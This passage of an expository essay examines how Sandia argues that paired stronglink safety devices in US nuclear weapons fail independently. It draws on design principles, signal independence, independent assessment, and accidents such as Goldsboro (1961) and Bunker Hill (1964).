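| Logic | A stray pattern, or a design flaw in one discriminator | A fault in the equipment that sends both signals |
| Design team | A mistake by one team | A mistake in the requirements given to both |

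No row covers every hazard, and a difference helps only if it changes how a device responds to the hazard. Suppose designers make the two stronglinks' housings from equally strong alloys, only one of which resists corrosion. This difference helps in a damp storage bunker but not in a crash that crushes the weapon, because both housings give way at the same load.

Under Littlewood and Miller's rule, diversity helps when accidents that are hard for device A are easier for device B, so counting the differences between the devices can be misleading. Two devices might have different shapes, materials, logic and designers and still fail at the same temperature, while two nearly identical devices at opposite ends of a weapon might survive most local damage. An engineer has to consider each hazard separately and work out how each device would respond.

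One simple way to make two similar devices differ is to mount them at right angles to each other. If the mechanism is most sensitive to shock in one direction, a single sharp blow will then stress one device more than the other. But a bomb that tumbles along the ground takes blows from many directions, which removes much of the benefit. Separating the two signal patterns in time has a similar limit. Brewer recommends as much separation as is practical, so that one momentary fault is less likely to affect both, but a shorted wire will probably still be shorted when the second pattern is due.

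Spacing also helps protect each device from a failure of the other. A stronglink that breaks up could damage its neighbor. Brewer quotes a safety requirement from a 1998 paper, which rules out this kind of chain of events as well as single events that damage or bypass both devices. Distance helps with debris or heat from the other device, but it helps less if a cable or bracket joins them.

Having separate teams design the two devices is the difference most likely to be overrated. It gives some protection against a calculation error by one team, but both teams receive requirements that follow from the same overall safety plan for the weapon. If that plan omits a kind of accident, neither team will design for it. Production can also give both devices the same fault, for example through a faulty soldering procedure, and separate design teams would not prevent this. Sandia Lab News describes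 workers at the Kansas City Plant assembling, welding and soldering the W76-1's safety parts by hand.

Brewer also recommends that independent teams review the designs for dependencies between them. These reviews matter because a list of differences can support an argument that the devices fail independently, but is not enough on its own.

### Space, weaklinks and simplicity

Plummer and Greenwood would like each stronglink in a pair to have separate weaklinks and its own energy coupling, the way energy crosses the gate. The detonator stronglink and its electrical partner had both, while the MC2935 and MC2969 had neither. The MC3831 pair used magnetic coupling in both stronglinks and only one kind of weaklink.

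Good weaklinks are scarce because they must fail early in an accident but last for decades in ordinary service. If only the capacitor qualifies, two quite different stronglinks will both depend on it in a fire.

Space is just as restrictive. In 1998, the oldest weapons had no unique-signal stronglinks, and their firing systems had no room for them. Ten years earlier, Kenderdine's main aims were a flatter device and better safety. One option was to lay the existing solenoids on their sides and add a right-angle drive, but the team did not want the extra complexity. A redesigned solenoid gave about the same energy at half the length.

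Two different devices are easier to fit if they are small, but small parts are harder to make accurately. Conventional machining could make features as small as about 200 microns (a fifth of a millimeter), with an error of about 50 microns in their outline, or a quarter of the feature's size. Newer methods borrowed from microchip manufacture were far more precise. However, if designers made both stronglinks by the same new method, a flaw in that method could affect both.

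Designers may be tempted to reuse designs at this scale too. Plummer and Greenwood describe a tiny silicon stronglink under development whose gate is a pop-up mirror that would control light instead of electricity. Its discriminator followed the design of one in a new detonator stronglink. A weapon with both devices would therefore have two very different gates but two discriminators of the same design. The pair would protect well against stray electricity, but less well against a flaw in the discriminator design, because both devices would share it.

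Unfamiliar materials can also be hard to make. Kenderdine reports that the brittle ferrite in magnetic shutters cracked so often in production that Sandia was studying other materials and processes.

One argument for simplicity is that each additional part is another that can fail. The W76-1's electrical stronglink has 250 pieces of 180 different kinds. If each piece had a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing the stronglink from opening when it should, the stronglink would fail to open about once in 400 attempts. Both stronglinks must open for the weapon to work, so a weapon with two devices like this would be a dud about once in 200 attempts.

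Complexity also makes safety harder to analyze. Stevens recalls a Sandia project of the late 1960s called HOTPOINT, which avoided classified details by using the wiring diagram of an imaginary electric stove, with switches reasonably representative of those in early weapons. A computer analysis suggested more possible failure paths than engineers could hope to examine. This helped persuade Stevens's group to look for a safety design that relied on a few parts that behaved predictably. In the later form of the rule, given by Donnell, designers keep the number of safety-critical components to a minimum, provided that the set is complete.

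Each stronglink can be simple and still differ from the other. Simple devices are also easier to compare, so an engineer is more likely to spot a weakness they share. Simplicity and diversity conflict when one design is clearly the best, because diversity then means using a second-best design for the other stronglink, which needs its own production line, tests and spare parts.

Replacing one of two identical devices with a less reliable one of a different design can make the pair safer. As an invented example, suppose the best design fails in one accident in a thousand, and a second copy of it fails in 20% of the accidents that defeat the first. Both copies then fail in one accident in 5,000. If the second copy is replaced with a cruder device that fails in one accident in a hundred, independently of the first, both devices fail in only one accident in 100,000. The pair is 20 times less likely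 to fail, even though the cruder device is ten times more likely to fail on its own than the copy it replaced. But if the cruder device failed in 30% of the accidents that defeat the first, two copies of the best design would be safer.

The cruder device would fail the usual limit of one in a thousand for each stronglink. That limit is easier to check than a limit on the pair, but it favors the best individual devices over the best pair.

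Cost also gives designers a reason to make the two devices similar. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees Sandia's weapons work, wants future warheads to share non-nuclear components. JASON (2016), a group of scientists that advises the US government, was asked to consider what common-mode failures could result. That study concerned defects shared by different types of warhead. Sharing parts between the two stronglinks in one warhead would also save money, but it would weaken the case for multiplying their failure probabilities.

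### TRUE-D

Sandia has been looking for other ways to make these devices. Miller and Moore (2016), in *2015 Summer Design Challenge*, present one team's discriminator, designed to be 3D printed. A printed discriminator paired with a machined one would avoid some shared production faults, but the two could still have the same mechanical weaknesses.

A more recent project, Time-Resolved Elastodynamic Discrimination (TRUE-D), might change the mechanism itself. It aims to make safety systems for new weapons cheaper and quicker to develop. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Laboratory Directed Research and Development 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the project produced new materials and design insights that help control how signals and power pass through the weapon. Sandia presents the technology as a reliable alternative to more complex mechanical safety systems. It has flown TRUE-D hardware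 on SkyFox, a low-cost test vehicle for hypersonic flight, with results it calls promising. In May, Sandia announced in *Developing new and improved safety technology for nuclear weapons* (2026) that TRUE-D would go into advanced systems through an NNSA program.

Sandia does not explain the mechanism in either account. Elastodynamics is the study of how vibrations travel through solids, so the device presumably uses these vibrations to recognize a signal or to carry power. If so, it would differ from an existing stronglink in several of the ways Brewer lists, including materials, type of energy and probably logic. The new device would have no equivalent of a worn ratchet or a damaged electrical contact in the older one.

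A TRUE-D device and the mechanical stronglink beside it would still go through the same crash and might depend on the same weaklink. Their signals could come from the same equipment, and Sandia might design both against the same list of credible accidents. Heat and crushing also change how a solid carries vibrations, so engineers would need to show that damage always makes the new device block energy. They have about fifty years of experience with mechanical stronglinks and much less with materials developed for this project.

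The SkyFox flight is of limited use here. A successful flight is evidence that hardware can survive and work in conditions like a real delivery. To be safe, the device has to stay shut in a fire or a wreck, and showing that it does requires different tests.

Much also depends on whether TRUE-D replaces one stronglink or both. Pairing it with a mechanical device could leave fewer shared weaknesses than pairing two mechanical devices. If designers used it for both because it was much simpler and cheaper, the weapon would have fewer parts that could fail, but an unforeseen flaw in the new materials could affect both devices.

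## Arguing for independence without failure data

After designers choose two different devices, someone has to argue that the differences justify multiplying their failure probabilities, even though there are almost no failures to count. Brewer, who joined Sandia's independent safety assessors in 2010, set out a method for this in slides from 2009 and 2014.

The method starts by defining two states as independent if the occurrence of one "does not provide any information regarding the likelihood" of the other. A state can be almost any condition, such as an open gate or a pattern in a computer's memory. This definition agrees with the formal product rule, but an engineer can also apply it to a drawing by asking what one device's failure would reveal about the other.

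Brewer warns that textbook definitions assume people can check for independence by collecting enough data in every relevant context. Weapon designers have little or no such data. In a statistics textbook quoted in the 2014 slides, Larsen and Marx concede that declaring events independent on other grounds is "a necessarily subjective endeavor" that comes down to reasonable judgment. Brewer accepts this but wants a technical case to support the judgment for each kind of environment.

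An engineer who knows of no link between two failures has not shown that there is none. Spray and Cooper (1993), in *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons*, make a similar point about damaged electrical systems. The exact response of a wrecked weapon's wiring is "unknown and unknowable", but it is not random, because the layout of a cable or circuit board makes some responses more likely than others.

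### Function, time and distance

In place of failure data, Brewer relies on three kinds of difference:

- Functional independence increases when the devices use different types of energy, logic, materials, mechanisms or methods of operation.
- Temporal independence increases when energy or information is present only briefly, or reaches the devices at well-separated times.
- Physical independence increases when a barrier or a substantial structure stands between them.

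The example for timing has two interlocks. One has viscous damping, like the closer on a heavy door, and needs 10 seconds to operate. The other has a spring pin that latches again if the interlock does not operate within 300 milliseconds. The slow interlock has to operate first. A single jolt is much too short to operate it, and a steady push does not supply the quick, well-timed action that the spring pin requires, so an accident would have to produce the steady push and then the quick action.

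This protection lasts only while the mechanisms are intact, because a crushed damper may not take 10 seconds. The devices need some functional or physical difference to protect against crushing. Brewer argues that the need for all three kinds grows as data become scarcer and the possible consequences more serious.

The three kinds overlap, and the slides present them only as aids for finding "tendencies toward independence". Complete separation is hard to achieve in anything built for a purpose. For example, both stronglinks have to open during one deliberate use of the weapon, so the design connects them.

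### A claim about high voltage

Brewer asks engineers to write their claims down as specific propositions and provides templates with blanks to fill in. Suppose that an invented weapon has one stronglink with electrical contacts and another with a magnetic shutter. A claim about that pair might go like this:

1. *Environment.* The weapon is exposed to high voltage, from lightning or a fallen power line, up to a stated maximum.
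2. *Positive claim.* The features that let the contact stronglink block energy are independent of those that let the magnetic stronglink block energy, with respect to that exposure.
3. *Negative claim.* An accidental arc across the contacts provides no information that helps to remove the isolation provided by the magnetic shutter.
4. *Attributes.* The engineers list the functional, temporal and physical differences that make the negative claim true.
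5. *Support.* They back each attribute with theory, analysis or tests.

The last two steps might produce a table like this one:

| Attribute | Kind | Support | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An air gap blocks current in one device, and a shutter blocks a magnetic field in the other | Functional | Electromagnetic theory, and high-voltage tests of each gate | Heat from an arc that damages both |
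| Each mechanism needs a long series of separate events, and a surge is soon over | Temporal | Analysis of how long surges last | A power line that stays live |
| A metal wall separates the devices | Physical | Calculations of the field behind the wall, and tests with the first device deliberately shorted | A crash that tears the wall |

Stating the claim both ways is useful because the positive version prompts the engineer to list differences between the devices, while the negative version prompts the engineer to imagine that one device has already failed. The last column is an addition to the templates. Without it, the exercise could easily become a list of reasons to agree with the claim.

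The negative template is also narrower than the definition. An arc across the contacts doesn't help move the shutter, so the claim holds as worded. But the arc is evidence of a very high voltage, which might threaten the magnetic stronglink too, and under the definition that evidence counts as information.

Engineers could repair the claim by showing that each device stays within its failure limit up to the stated maximum voltage. If the contacts then failed below that maximum, the most likely explanation would be a defect in that particular device, from which engineers could infer much less about the magnetic one.

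### Would both devices need to change?

Brewer suggests checking such a claim by imagining a change in the electrical energy or signal that enables the safety features. If engineers would have to modify both features to keep them safe, the two may not be independent.

In the invented pair, a new pattern for the contact stronglink would require a new discriminator in that stronglink but no change to the other. A new voltage for the pulses that drive the mechanisms might require different solenoids in both. The devices therefore have separate logic but depend on the same kind of drive power. This dependence may be acceptable, since the discriminators are there to stop stray current from opening a gate, but a reviewer could check it for shared failures.

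Engineers can use the question to find shared dependence on the signal meant to open the devices, but they can miss other shared weaknesses. Two housings made from the same alloy would pass, because a new signal would not require a change to either. Brewer notes that engineers can adapt the question to other key elements of the safety design. For instance, they might ask whether both housings would need a redesign if the alloy turned out to be weaker than specified.

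A companion question concerns mechanical energy or information, such as the forces a weapon experiences in flight. Here, a single feature that would have to change is enough to raise suspicion, because it may mean that the system already holds information that should come only from a deliberate human action or from the physical conditions of normal operation.

### Two signals from one source

Two stronglinks with nothing mechanical in common can still open together if a single fault produces both of their unique signals, so a separate argument is needed to show that the signals are independent.

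According to *Mathematical Aspects of Unique Signal Assessment* (Cooper, 2002), Sandia's goal by the early 1980s was "double intent", meaning two signals that people deliberately start, with different and unrelated patterns. Early weapons had taken the trajectory stronglink's signal entirely from events in flight, which an accident can resemble. In the late 1970s, designers of the B83 bomb combined the human intent signal with the flight signal and sent the result to the trajectory stronglink. This made an accidental flight less dangerous, but both stronglinks now depended on the same human signal. Cooper calls this an interim solution that compromised independence. Even for the later SRAM II missile, the Air Force agreed to supply two signals that were separate but not independent.

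If both patterns are stored in one place, one fault in the equipment that reads the memory could release both. In slides from 2009, Brewer advises supplying the signals only when operations require them, and not storing them in memory or as an algorithm. An algorithm counts as storage because a program that can regenerate a pattern effectively contains it. Cooper is less strict in *Communication techniques for safely transmitting and verifying unique signals*, allowing that a system with intermediate memory can be acceptably safe, but warns that improper use brings "a false sense of complacency".

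Deriving both patterns from one small input causes the same problem, but it is harder to see. In one design from outside Sandia, the crew would enter five keystrokes, and software would expand them into two 24-event patterns. Two unrelated patterns of that length allow about 280 trillion combinations. Five keystrokes on a ten-key pad allow only 100,000, however long the output is. More importantly, an accident that reproduced the input would produce both signals, so requiring a second pattern adds no protection against it. Cooper judged that the shared keystrokes made the two subsystems "highly dependent", and noted that nobody had intended this dependence, which the complexity of the software had hidden.

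For the signals, Brewer asks which parts of the system someone would have to modify if a pattern changed. Ideally, only the source of the signal and the stronglink that recognizes it would need modifying. If a computer between them would too, it probably holds some of the pattern. Spray and Cooper point out that keeping the pattern out of such equipment also saves engineers from having to design, analyze or test it for a safe response in an accident, which would be prohibitively expensive for a whole weapon system. Engineers can concentrate on the source and the stronglink instead.

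Separation in time also protects each signal from stray communications. Cooper passes on an analogy from Stan Spray, one of the originators of the unique signal. In it, a control message is the word "Albuquerque", sent by telephone, and the danger is that a crossed line will carry somebody else's conversation to the receiver. People say "Albuquerque" in conversation, and nobody can estimate how often. If the sender instead makes eleven calls, each with one letter, the lines would have to cross eleven times, with the right letter each time. In 1989, Sandia adopted the equivalent rule for digital systems, which is to send one event per message.

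The two patterns must also be unrelated, so that a process that happens to generate one is no more likely to generate the other. Engineers use mathematics to check pairs of patterns for resemblances, and Cooper reports that experienced staff can reject a pattern just because something about it bothers them.

Good signal design addresses only part of the risk. Most of the one-in-a-thousand failure probability allowed for each stronglink is for damaged hardware, and independent signals provide no evidence about whether one crash could damage both devices.

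### From difference to one in a thousand

Perry D'Antonio, another Sandia engineer, gave a condition for safety subsystems in 1998 that Brewer quotes. Each must "serve its purpose even if the other subsystems are defeated, damaged, or fail". With that condition included, the whole argument for a pair of stronglinks has four premises:

1. The environments that the engineers considered include every credible accident.
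2. In each of those environments, each stronglink fails with a probability of at most one in a thousand.
3. Each stronglink still does its job after the other has failed or been bypassed.
4. Within each environment, no common cause makes the two failures coincide more often than chance would.

If all four are true, the probability that both fail is at most one in a million in every credible accident.

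No one can know that the list of environments in premise 1 is complete. Sandia tries to rely on the list less by requiring designers to demonstrate safety without precise accident scenarios. Even so, in 2011 slides, Donnell listed unforeseen "Black Swans" among future challenges and cautioned that the most severe environment is not necessarily the most hazardous. Hundreds of tests without a failure support premise 2 only modestly, and only for one set of conditions.

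D'Antonio's condition (premise 3) is the easiest to test. Engineers can disable one stronglink and check that the other still blocks energy. If the second device relied on the first for support, shielding or a correct signal, the test would have a good chance of revealing it.

Passing that test does not establish premise 4. In the earlier example of severe accidents, B would pass because A never affected it, yet B failed a hundred times more often than usual in the accidents that defeated A. Disabling A in a workshop shows how A's failure affects B, but in a real accident A's failure is also evidence that the accident is severe. D'Antonio's requirement also covers single events that defeat both subsystems, and that part is much harder to test.

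Premise 4 therefore depends mostly on the list of functional, temporal and physical differences. The main objection to the method is that such a list can't show that B would survive at least 999 of every 1,000 accidents that defeat A, as the calculation requires. The list can make a double failure look unlikely, but no step in the procedure converts differences in energy and timing, or a wall between the devices, into 999 rather than 990 or 900. Two competent engineers could fill in the same template and disagree by a factor of ten about how often B fails when A does, with no data to settle it.

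Brewer's 2018 slides describe the aim as "independent failure causes". This is easier to argue for than the claim that one device's failure gives no information about the other's, but it is also weaker. One device might fail from crushing and the other from heat, and although these are different causes, the same crash could produce both.

Plausible assumptions about independence have produced badly wrong probability estimates. Cooper describes a keypad whose designers treated eight keystrokes as independent choices among 16 keys. They calculated a probability of about 2 in 10 billion that an accident would enter the signal. Slightly more complicated assumptions, in which one keystroke could make another more likely, raised the figure to about 4 in 1,000. D'Antonio asked the analysts whether adding more unused keys around the keypad would make it seem even safer.

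Three proposals from defense contractors went wrong in another way, and all three contained essentially the same oversight. They put a large number of software checks in front of the unique signal. Cooper's generic version has 429 checks, and multiplying together a one-in-two chance of passing each by accident gives about a 7 in 10¹³⁰ chance of passing them all. Although the checks examined many different things, they all reported their results through the same single bit, so all 429 could pass if that bit stuck.

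### Simple devices and known physics

Sandia responds to the charge of subjectivity by arguing that stronglinks are unusually easy for engineers to judge. A stronglink is a mechanical device that does one thing, so a dependence is easier to find in it than in a keypad with hundreds of lines of software. A stronglink's safety depends on what Donnell calls first principles, meaning inherent characteristics of a material such as melting temperature, conductivity or strength. These make the response predictable, which Donnell defines as certain to happen, based on properties that engineers can identify, analyze, test, control and verify.

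Designers can reduce the number of parts that the argument has to cover. Brewer recommends separating the causes of safety failures from the causes of reliability failures inside a single stronglink, so that a broken piece elsewhere in the mechanism might make the weapon a dud but would leave the shutter in place and the weapon safe. An assessor of a stronglink with 250 pieces could then concentrate on the few that keep energy out.

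The reply is strongest for fires. In an illustration from Donnell's slides, the weaklink capacitor fails at 300°F and the stronglink at 1,100°F. If the two heat up together, the weaklink fails first, whatever is burning. Nobody has to estimate how often such fires happen, and the argument relies on a dependable connection between the two temperatures rather than on independence.

Real hardware has not always provided that connection. Plummer and Greenwood report that in the first generation of stronglinks, the capacitor was not always close to the stronglinks, so a local hot spot could damage a stronglink before the capacitor failed. The engineers had the melting points right, but their assumption that both parts would experience the same fire was weak. Designers therefore prefer to put weaklinks beside the stronglinks they protect.

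Engineers have also been wrong about materials. Around 1970, Sandia's safety department filled a "burned board room" with charred circuit boards, wires and switches to show managers and visiting officials that parts they trusted behaved unpredictably in fires. Weaver remarks that most engineers of the 1950s and 1960s had also believed their designs were safe. Experiments corrected them, which supports the physical approach, but their earlier confidence had not shown whether the designs were safe. Engineers now combine such tests with computer models of mechanical, thermal and electrical damage, using the tests to calibrate the models and to explore accidents too complex to simulate.

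Known physics answers part of the objection. If both devices can withstand everything in a given environment by a wide margin, differences in severity within that environment matter little, and a failure of one is little evidence about the conditions facing the other. The remaining failures come mostly from defects, such as a bad weld or a part made from the wrong material. The physics of a sound device does not limit how often a factory makes a defective one, or how often both devices in a pair are defective. Cooper notes that Sandia designs both the intent and the trajectory stronglinks and that the same production agency makes them, despite a concerted effort to use different designers and operating principles. So the reply gives good reason to think that double failures are rare, but does little to justify a conditional probability of one in a thousand.

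### Independent safety assessment

Because the argument depends on judgment, Sandia has an independent safety assessment group examine it. Sandia set up the group in 1968, after bombers carrying nuclear weapons crashed near Palomares in Spain and Thule in Greenland. The group has its own funding, reports directly to Sandia's executives and can challenge any aspect of a weapon's safety at any point in the weapon's life. The group is small, with eight engineers, a technician, an administrator and a manager, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Center 400 Surety Assessment, Engineering & Analysis* (2014). Certified assessors must demonstrate their competence every year, and the group's 21 areas of expertise include explosives, transport safety and the history of past weapons.

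Sandia describes the process as assert, challenge and conclude. The design team asserts that the weapon meets its requirements, and the assessors and separate red teams look for reasons it might not. Donnell puts the whole burden of proof on the designers and expects everyone else to challenge them aggressively. For a new or refurbished weapon, the process concludes with a formal release to the Defense Department, which can include limitations and exceptions.

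Plummer and Greenwood explain that the assessors' report lists a weapon's departures from the safety principles rather than rating the weapon as good or acceptable. This suits a claim of independence, because a reviewer can find a shared cause but can't certify that none exists.

Assessors have some advantages over designers. They see many types of weapon, so they may recognize a weakness that caused trouble elsewhere. They have time to investigate a single doubtful premise, and they are free of what Brewer calls the "my baby" issue, a designer's attachment to the design. They could also fill in the last column of the high-voltage table, which the designers have little incentive to do.

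A clean review adds some confidence. As an invented example, suppose that one pair of stronglinks in ten has a hidden shared weakness and that a review catches nine in ten of these weaknesses. If the review finds nothing, the chance that the pair has such a weakness falls from 10% to about 1.1%. Suppose also that the weakness would make B fail in half of the accidents that defeat A. Even after the clean review, that possibility alone makes the probability of B failing, given that A has failed, about one in 180, but the calculation needs one in a thousand.

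A second, equally good review that also found no weaknesses would reduce that contribution to about one in 1,800, assuming that the second team catches nine in ten of the weaknesses that the first team missed. But if both teams trained at Sandia, worked from the same list of accidents and knew that someone else was also checking, they might well miss the same ones. Study groups from the Energy and Defense Departments, and the outside reviews that Congress authorizes, bring in people with different backgrounds, but they too get much of their information about the devices from the laboratories.

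## Looking for causes that both devices share

A reviewer can refute a claim that two stronglinks fail independently by finding just one cause that defeats both. Past accidents are a natural place to look, but the best-documented ones date from the 1960s, before stronglinks existed. They show what an accident can do to a set of safety devices, not how often a modern pair would fail together.

### Goldsboro

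At about 12:30 a.m. on January 24, 1961, a B-52 carrying two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs crashed near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Bickelman (1961) describes the events in *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base*, written for Sandia. During refueling over the Atlantic, the tanker crew noticed fuel leaking from the bomber's right wing. The leak grew into a rupture that drained 37,000 pounds of fuel in two minutes. The plane broke up while the pilot was rehearsing a landing at about 10,000 feet to check the controls. Five of the eight crew members survived. The crew reported that when they bailed out, both bombs were still aboard and every switch was on "safe".

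Both bombs then fell from the wreck. A Mark 39 dropped on purpose armed itself in stages. As it left the plane, rods pulled out of its casing and started a small generator, which set off a battery. A timer and a pressure switch held back later stages until the bomb had fallen far enough. Investigators found the devices in these states:

| Device | Weapon 1, which came down by parachute | Weapon 2, which fell free |
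|---|---|---|
| Arming rods | Out | Out |
| Low-voltage battery | Fired | Fired |
| Timer | Ran to the end | Stopped by the impact after 12 to 15 seconds |
| Pressure switch | All contacts closed | Not listed |
| High-voltage battery | Fired | Not fired |
| High-voltage safing switch | Safe | Not listed |
| Arm/safe switch | Safe | Indicator on "arm", but contacts never reached that position |

Safety pins normally held the rods in place until a crew member pulled a lanyard from the cockpit to remove the pins. As the plane twisted apart, it pulled the lanyards and freed the rods on both bombs. According to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), the head of Strategic Air Command had complained about the lanyards in 1959, and a program to remove them was already under way.

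From then on, Weapon 1's devices mostly did what their designers intended, because the bomb really was falling under a parachute. In 1958, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had called the risk of an accidental detonation negligible, partly because four separate control mechanisms had to operate first. Suppose each of four such mechanisms had a one-in-a-hundred chance of operating by accident. If they were independent, the chance of all four operating would be one in 100 million. But if an accidental drop always operates three of them, the chance of all four operating in such a drop is one in a hundred.

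### How close Weapon 1 came

Accounts of the accident differ on how many safety devices failed to stop the sequence. According to *Brush with Catastrophe?*, the claim that five of six interlocks had operated comes from a book by the physicist Ralph Lapp. Robert McNamara, who became defense secretary days before the crash, later said that all but one of six or seven steps had been completed. In *Information Supplied by Nuclear Weapons Historian Chuck Hansen*, Hansen puts the number at three of four arming safety devices. Parker Jones, a Sandia safety supervisor, gave the same count in a 1969 memo that Weaver quotes, and concluded that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe.

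Maggelet (2013), in *Goldsboro 19 steps away from detonation*, replies that neither bomb was close to exploding. The arm/safe switch needed power from the aircraft, which two crew members in separate positions controlled, and the bomb's own batteries could not turn it. Maggelet says two other switches also blocked the firing circuit in Weapon 1. Bickelman found all the contacts closed in one of them, the pressure switch, so it could not have blocked the circuit. The other, the high-voltage safing switch, had stayed on "safe".

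That leaves two switches. Bickelman credits only the arm/safe switch, calling it the primary safing device, and does not explain what the other contributed. If one arming signal would have moved both switches, they were effectively one obstacle to it. If they needed separate signals, Weapon 1 was further from detonating than Jones believed. To tell which is true, we need to know how the switches were connected, not just how many stayed on "safe".

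The records also conflict about Weapon 2. According to a 1987 Sandia review quoted in Wellerstein's *The final switch* (2013), the weapon's conventional explosive detonated on impact. People at the site first assumed the same when they saw the crater. Bickelman concluded that it had not detonated, because the recovered parts were all inside the hole and their condition was inconsistent with a detonation. Bickelman's 1961 account is better evidence because it rests on an inspection of the wreckage.

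Weapon 2 was not close to a nuclear explosion either, because its high-voltage battery had not fired. But the impact turned the indicator on its arm/safe switch to "arm" and broke the switch internally. The same type of switch had kept Weapon 1 safe. A crash could therefore both start the arming sequence and damage the switch meant to stop it, so the switch's record in undamaged aircraft is little help in estimating its chance of failing in a crash.

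### The record of ready/safe switches

The arm/safe switch was one of the ready/safe switches that preceded stronglinks. Donnell counts 25 inadvertent operations of the switch between 1961 and 1981, slightly more than one a year. Wellerstein quotes a Sandia film that mentions "some 30-some incidents", and Maggelet puts the number at about three dozen. The causes included connector pins smashed by loading crews, faults in the aircraft's control equipment and mistakes by aircrews. Maggelet says that in every case only the switch moved and the firing circuit stayed uncharged.

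These counts do not give a failure rate without the number of switches in service, and they may be incomplete. The National Security Archive notes that the armed services were reluctant to provide accident data for a 1959 Sandia safety study.

Even so, the record matters for an accident like Goldsboro, because a switch that moved to "arm" before takeoff could stay there until the crash. Jones knew of several weapons that had flown in this condition. As an invented example, suppose that one flight in 10,000 carried a bomb with its switch wrongly on "arm", and that an accidental drop always operated the bomb's other devices. The chance that such a drop left no working barrier would be at least one in 10,000, however reliable the other devices were in storage. The aircraft's breakup could raise that chance by shorting the wires that led to the switch. McNamara said in 1963 that two wires had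 failed to cross in the accident.

These figures do not apply to stronglinks. A short circuit that could move a ready/safe switch is very unlikely to produce a 24-event pattern, and a wrong event locks most stronglinks. Recognizing a deliberate drop is still difficult, however. Sandia Laboratories' *Approaches for Achieving Nuclear Weapon Electrical System Safety in Abnormal Environments* (1972) acknowledges that a device that senses flight can rule out a slow crash or a fire but cannot clearly distinguish an intended drop from an accidental one.

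If a trajectory stronglink takes its signal only from flight, it will probably open in an accidental drop. The intent stronglink then provides all the protection, so the pair can be credited with a failure probability of one in a thousand, not one in a million. The 1972 paper suggests locking the flight sensor until it receives a separate signal. This helps only if that signal and the intent signal come from different sources, which they do not in the B83 bomb.

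### Bunker Hill

On December 8, 1964, a B-58 bomber carrying five nuclear weapons was taxiing with other aircraft in an exercise at Bunker Hill Air Force Base in Indiana. According to the official narrative quoted by Donnell, the plane ahead increased power while the B-58 was turning onto an icy runway. The jet blast, the ice and the B-58's own power together pushed it off the taxiway. Its left landing gear struck a concrete manhole box, and the plane caught fire. Parts of all five weapons burned, contaminating the area around the crash.

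The weapons went from extreme cold to intense heat, a combination that Wolfgang says their designers had not anticipated. Separate tests in cold and in fire would not necessarily have covered it. A metal part shrinks in the cold and may become brittle, and sudden heating then expands its outside before its inside. Two stronglinks that each passed both tests could still jam or crack during the change from cold to heat.

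A longer list of tests would not solve the problem, because the number of combinations grows quickly. The 1972 Sandia paper lists six abnormal conditions (fire, crushing, severe shock, lightning, flooding and fragments) and omits extreme cold. Those six make 30 sequences of two different conditions. If each sequence and each single condition needed the 700 failure-free tests that Brewer mentions, one device would need 25,200 tests. Those would show only that its chance of failing in each case is below one in a thousand, at 50% confidence.

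Accidents have continued to involve combinations of conditions that nobody would think to specify. In 2008, a maintenance crew investigating a faulty sensor in a Minuteman III silo in Wyoming discovered that a fire had burned there five days earlier without damaging the warhead. Weaver lists the contributing conditions as a power interruption, a battery charger leaking hydrogen, poor air circulation, a flammable shotgun case and a lot of duct tape on the missile's cables.

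The one-in-a-million figure depends on the claim that engineers have considered every credible environment, and both accidents weaken that claim. Neither is evidence that two stronglinks would have failed together, because Bunker Hill's weapons had no stronglinks and the silo fire did not reach the warhead. Bunker Hill was one of the accidents that led Sandia to look for safety features that would work without a precise description of the accident.

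### A false assumption used twice

Safety devices can also appear independent because analysts made the same mistake about each. A fault tree is a diagram of how component failures could combine to cause an accident. Where several failures must all occur, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. Stevens says the method reached Sandia between late 1964 and mid-1966.

Plummer and Greenwood describe how analysts built large matrices of probabilities and elaborate computer models on the old assumptions about melting solder and shorts to ground. The models became more sophisticated but not more accurate, and they treated one kind of accident environment at a time. When Sandia's safety engineers burned and crushed real parts, circuit boards melted and shorted to unexpected places, wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch, and impacts forced switches closed.

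A simple example shows how much damage one assumption can do. Suppose that two circuits each have to go dead in a fire, and that an analyst calculates a one-in-a-thousand chance of either staying live because the solder will melt. Multiplying gives one in a million. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the assumption about solder is wrong, in which case each circuit stays live in a tenth of fires. The probability that both stay live becomes

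0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0005

or about one in 2,000. Almost all of that comes from the possibility that the analyst is wrong. Making the circuits more reliable under the original assumption would hardly change it. Adding a third circuit with the same solder would lower it to about one in 20,000, but the analyst would have calculated one in a billion.

Correcting the assumptions did not immediately change the weapons. In 1974, Sandia vice president Glenn Fowler signed a letter arguing that seven air-delivered weapons needed modification or retirement. According to the National Security Archive (2022), defense officials who saw a display of burned and crushed hardware reacted angrily because they took it as a challenge to their management of the stockpile. A formal review in the mid-1970s concluded that analysts could not calculate how unsafe a weapon was in some abnormal environments.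 Senior officials chose further study and gradual improvement, reasoning that no accidental detonation had occurred.

Modern stronglinks depend on better-tested assumptions, such as the temperature at which a metal softens. But if the analyses of both devices use the same computer model of a fire, an error in that model could make both devices look safer than they are. An assessor can look for shared errors like this by listing the assumptions in each device's analysis, marking those that appear in both, and estimating the pair's failure probability if each shared assumption were wrong.

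### Fire and the weaklink

A sufficiently hot and long fire will make any two stronglinks fail, however different their mechanisms. In such a fire, the probability that one stronglink fails given that the other has failed approaches one, so multiplying their ordinary failure probabilities doesn't give the probability that both fail. The weaklink therefore has to fail before the stronglinks do, and permanently. If the weaklink were a capacitor that recovered as it cooled, the weapon could still work after both stronglinks were damaged.

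In Donnell's illustration, the weaklink fails at 300°F and the stronglink at 1,100°F. If both start at 70°F, the weaklink has to warm by 230 degrees and the stronglink by 1,030. At steady heating rates, the stronglink would fail first only if it warmed about four and a half times as fast as the weaklink. That margin is wide when both parts sit in the same flames, but much narrower if flames reach the stronglink from one side while the weaklink sits behind insulation or a heavy piece of metal. Local heating of this kind threatened the first generation of stronglinks.

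Engineers need to avoid loss of assured safety, in which the barriers fail while the weapon could still work. With two stronglinks in series, this happens if both fail before any weaklink does. An analyst can estimate its probability by simulating many fires and giving each part a temperature history and a failure temperature, allowing for differences between fires and between manufactured parts. The estimate is the proportion of simulated fires in which both stronglinks fail first.

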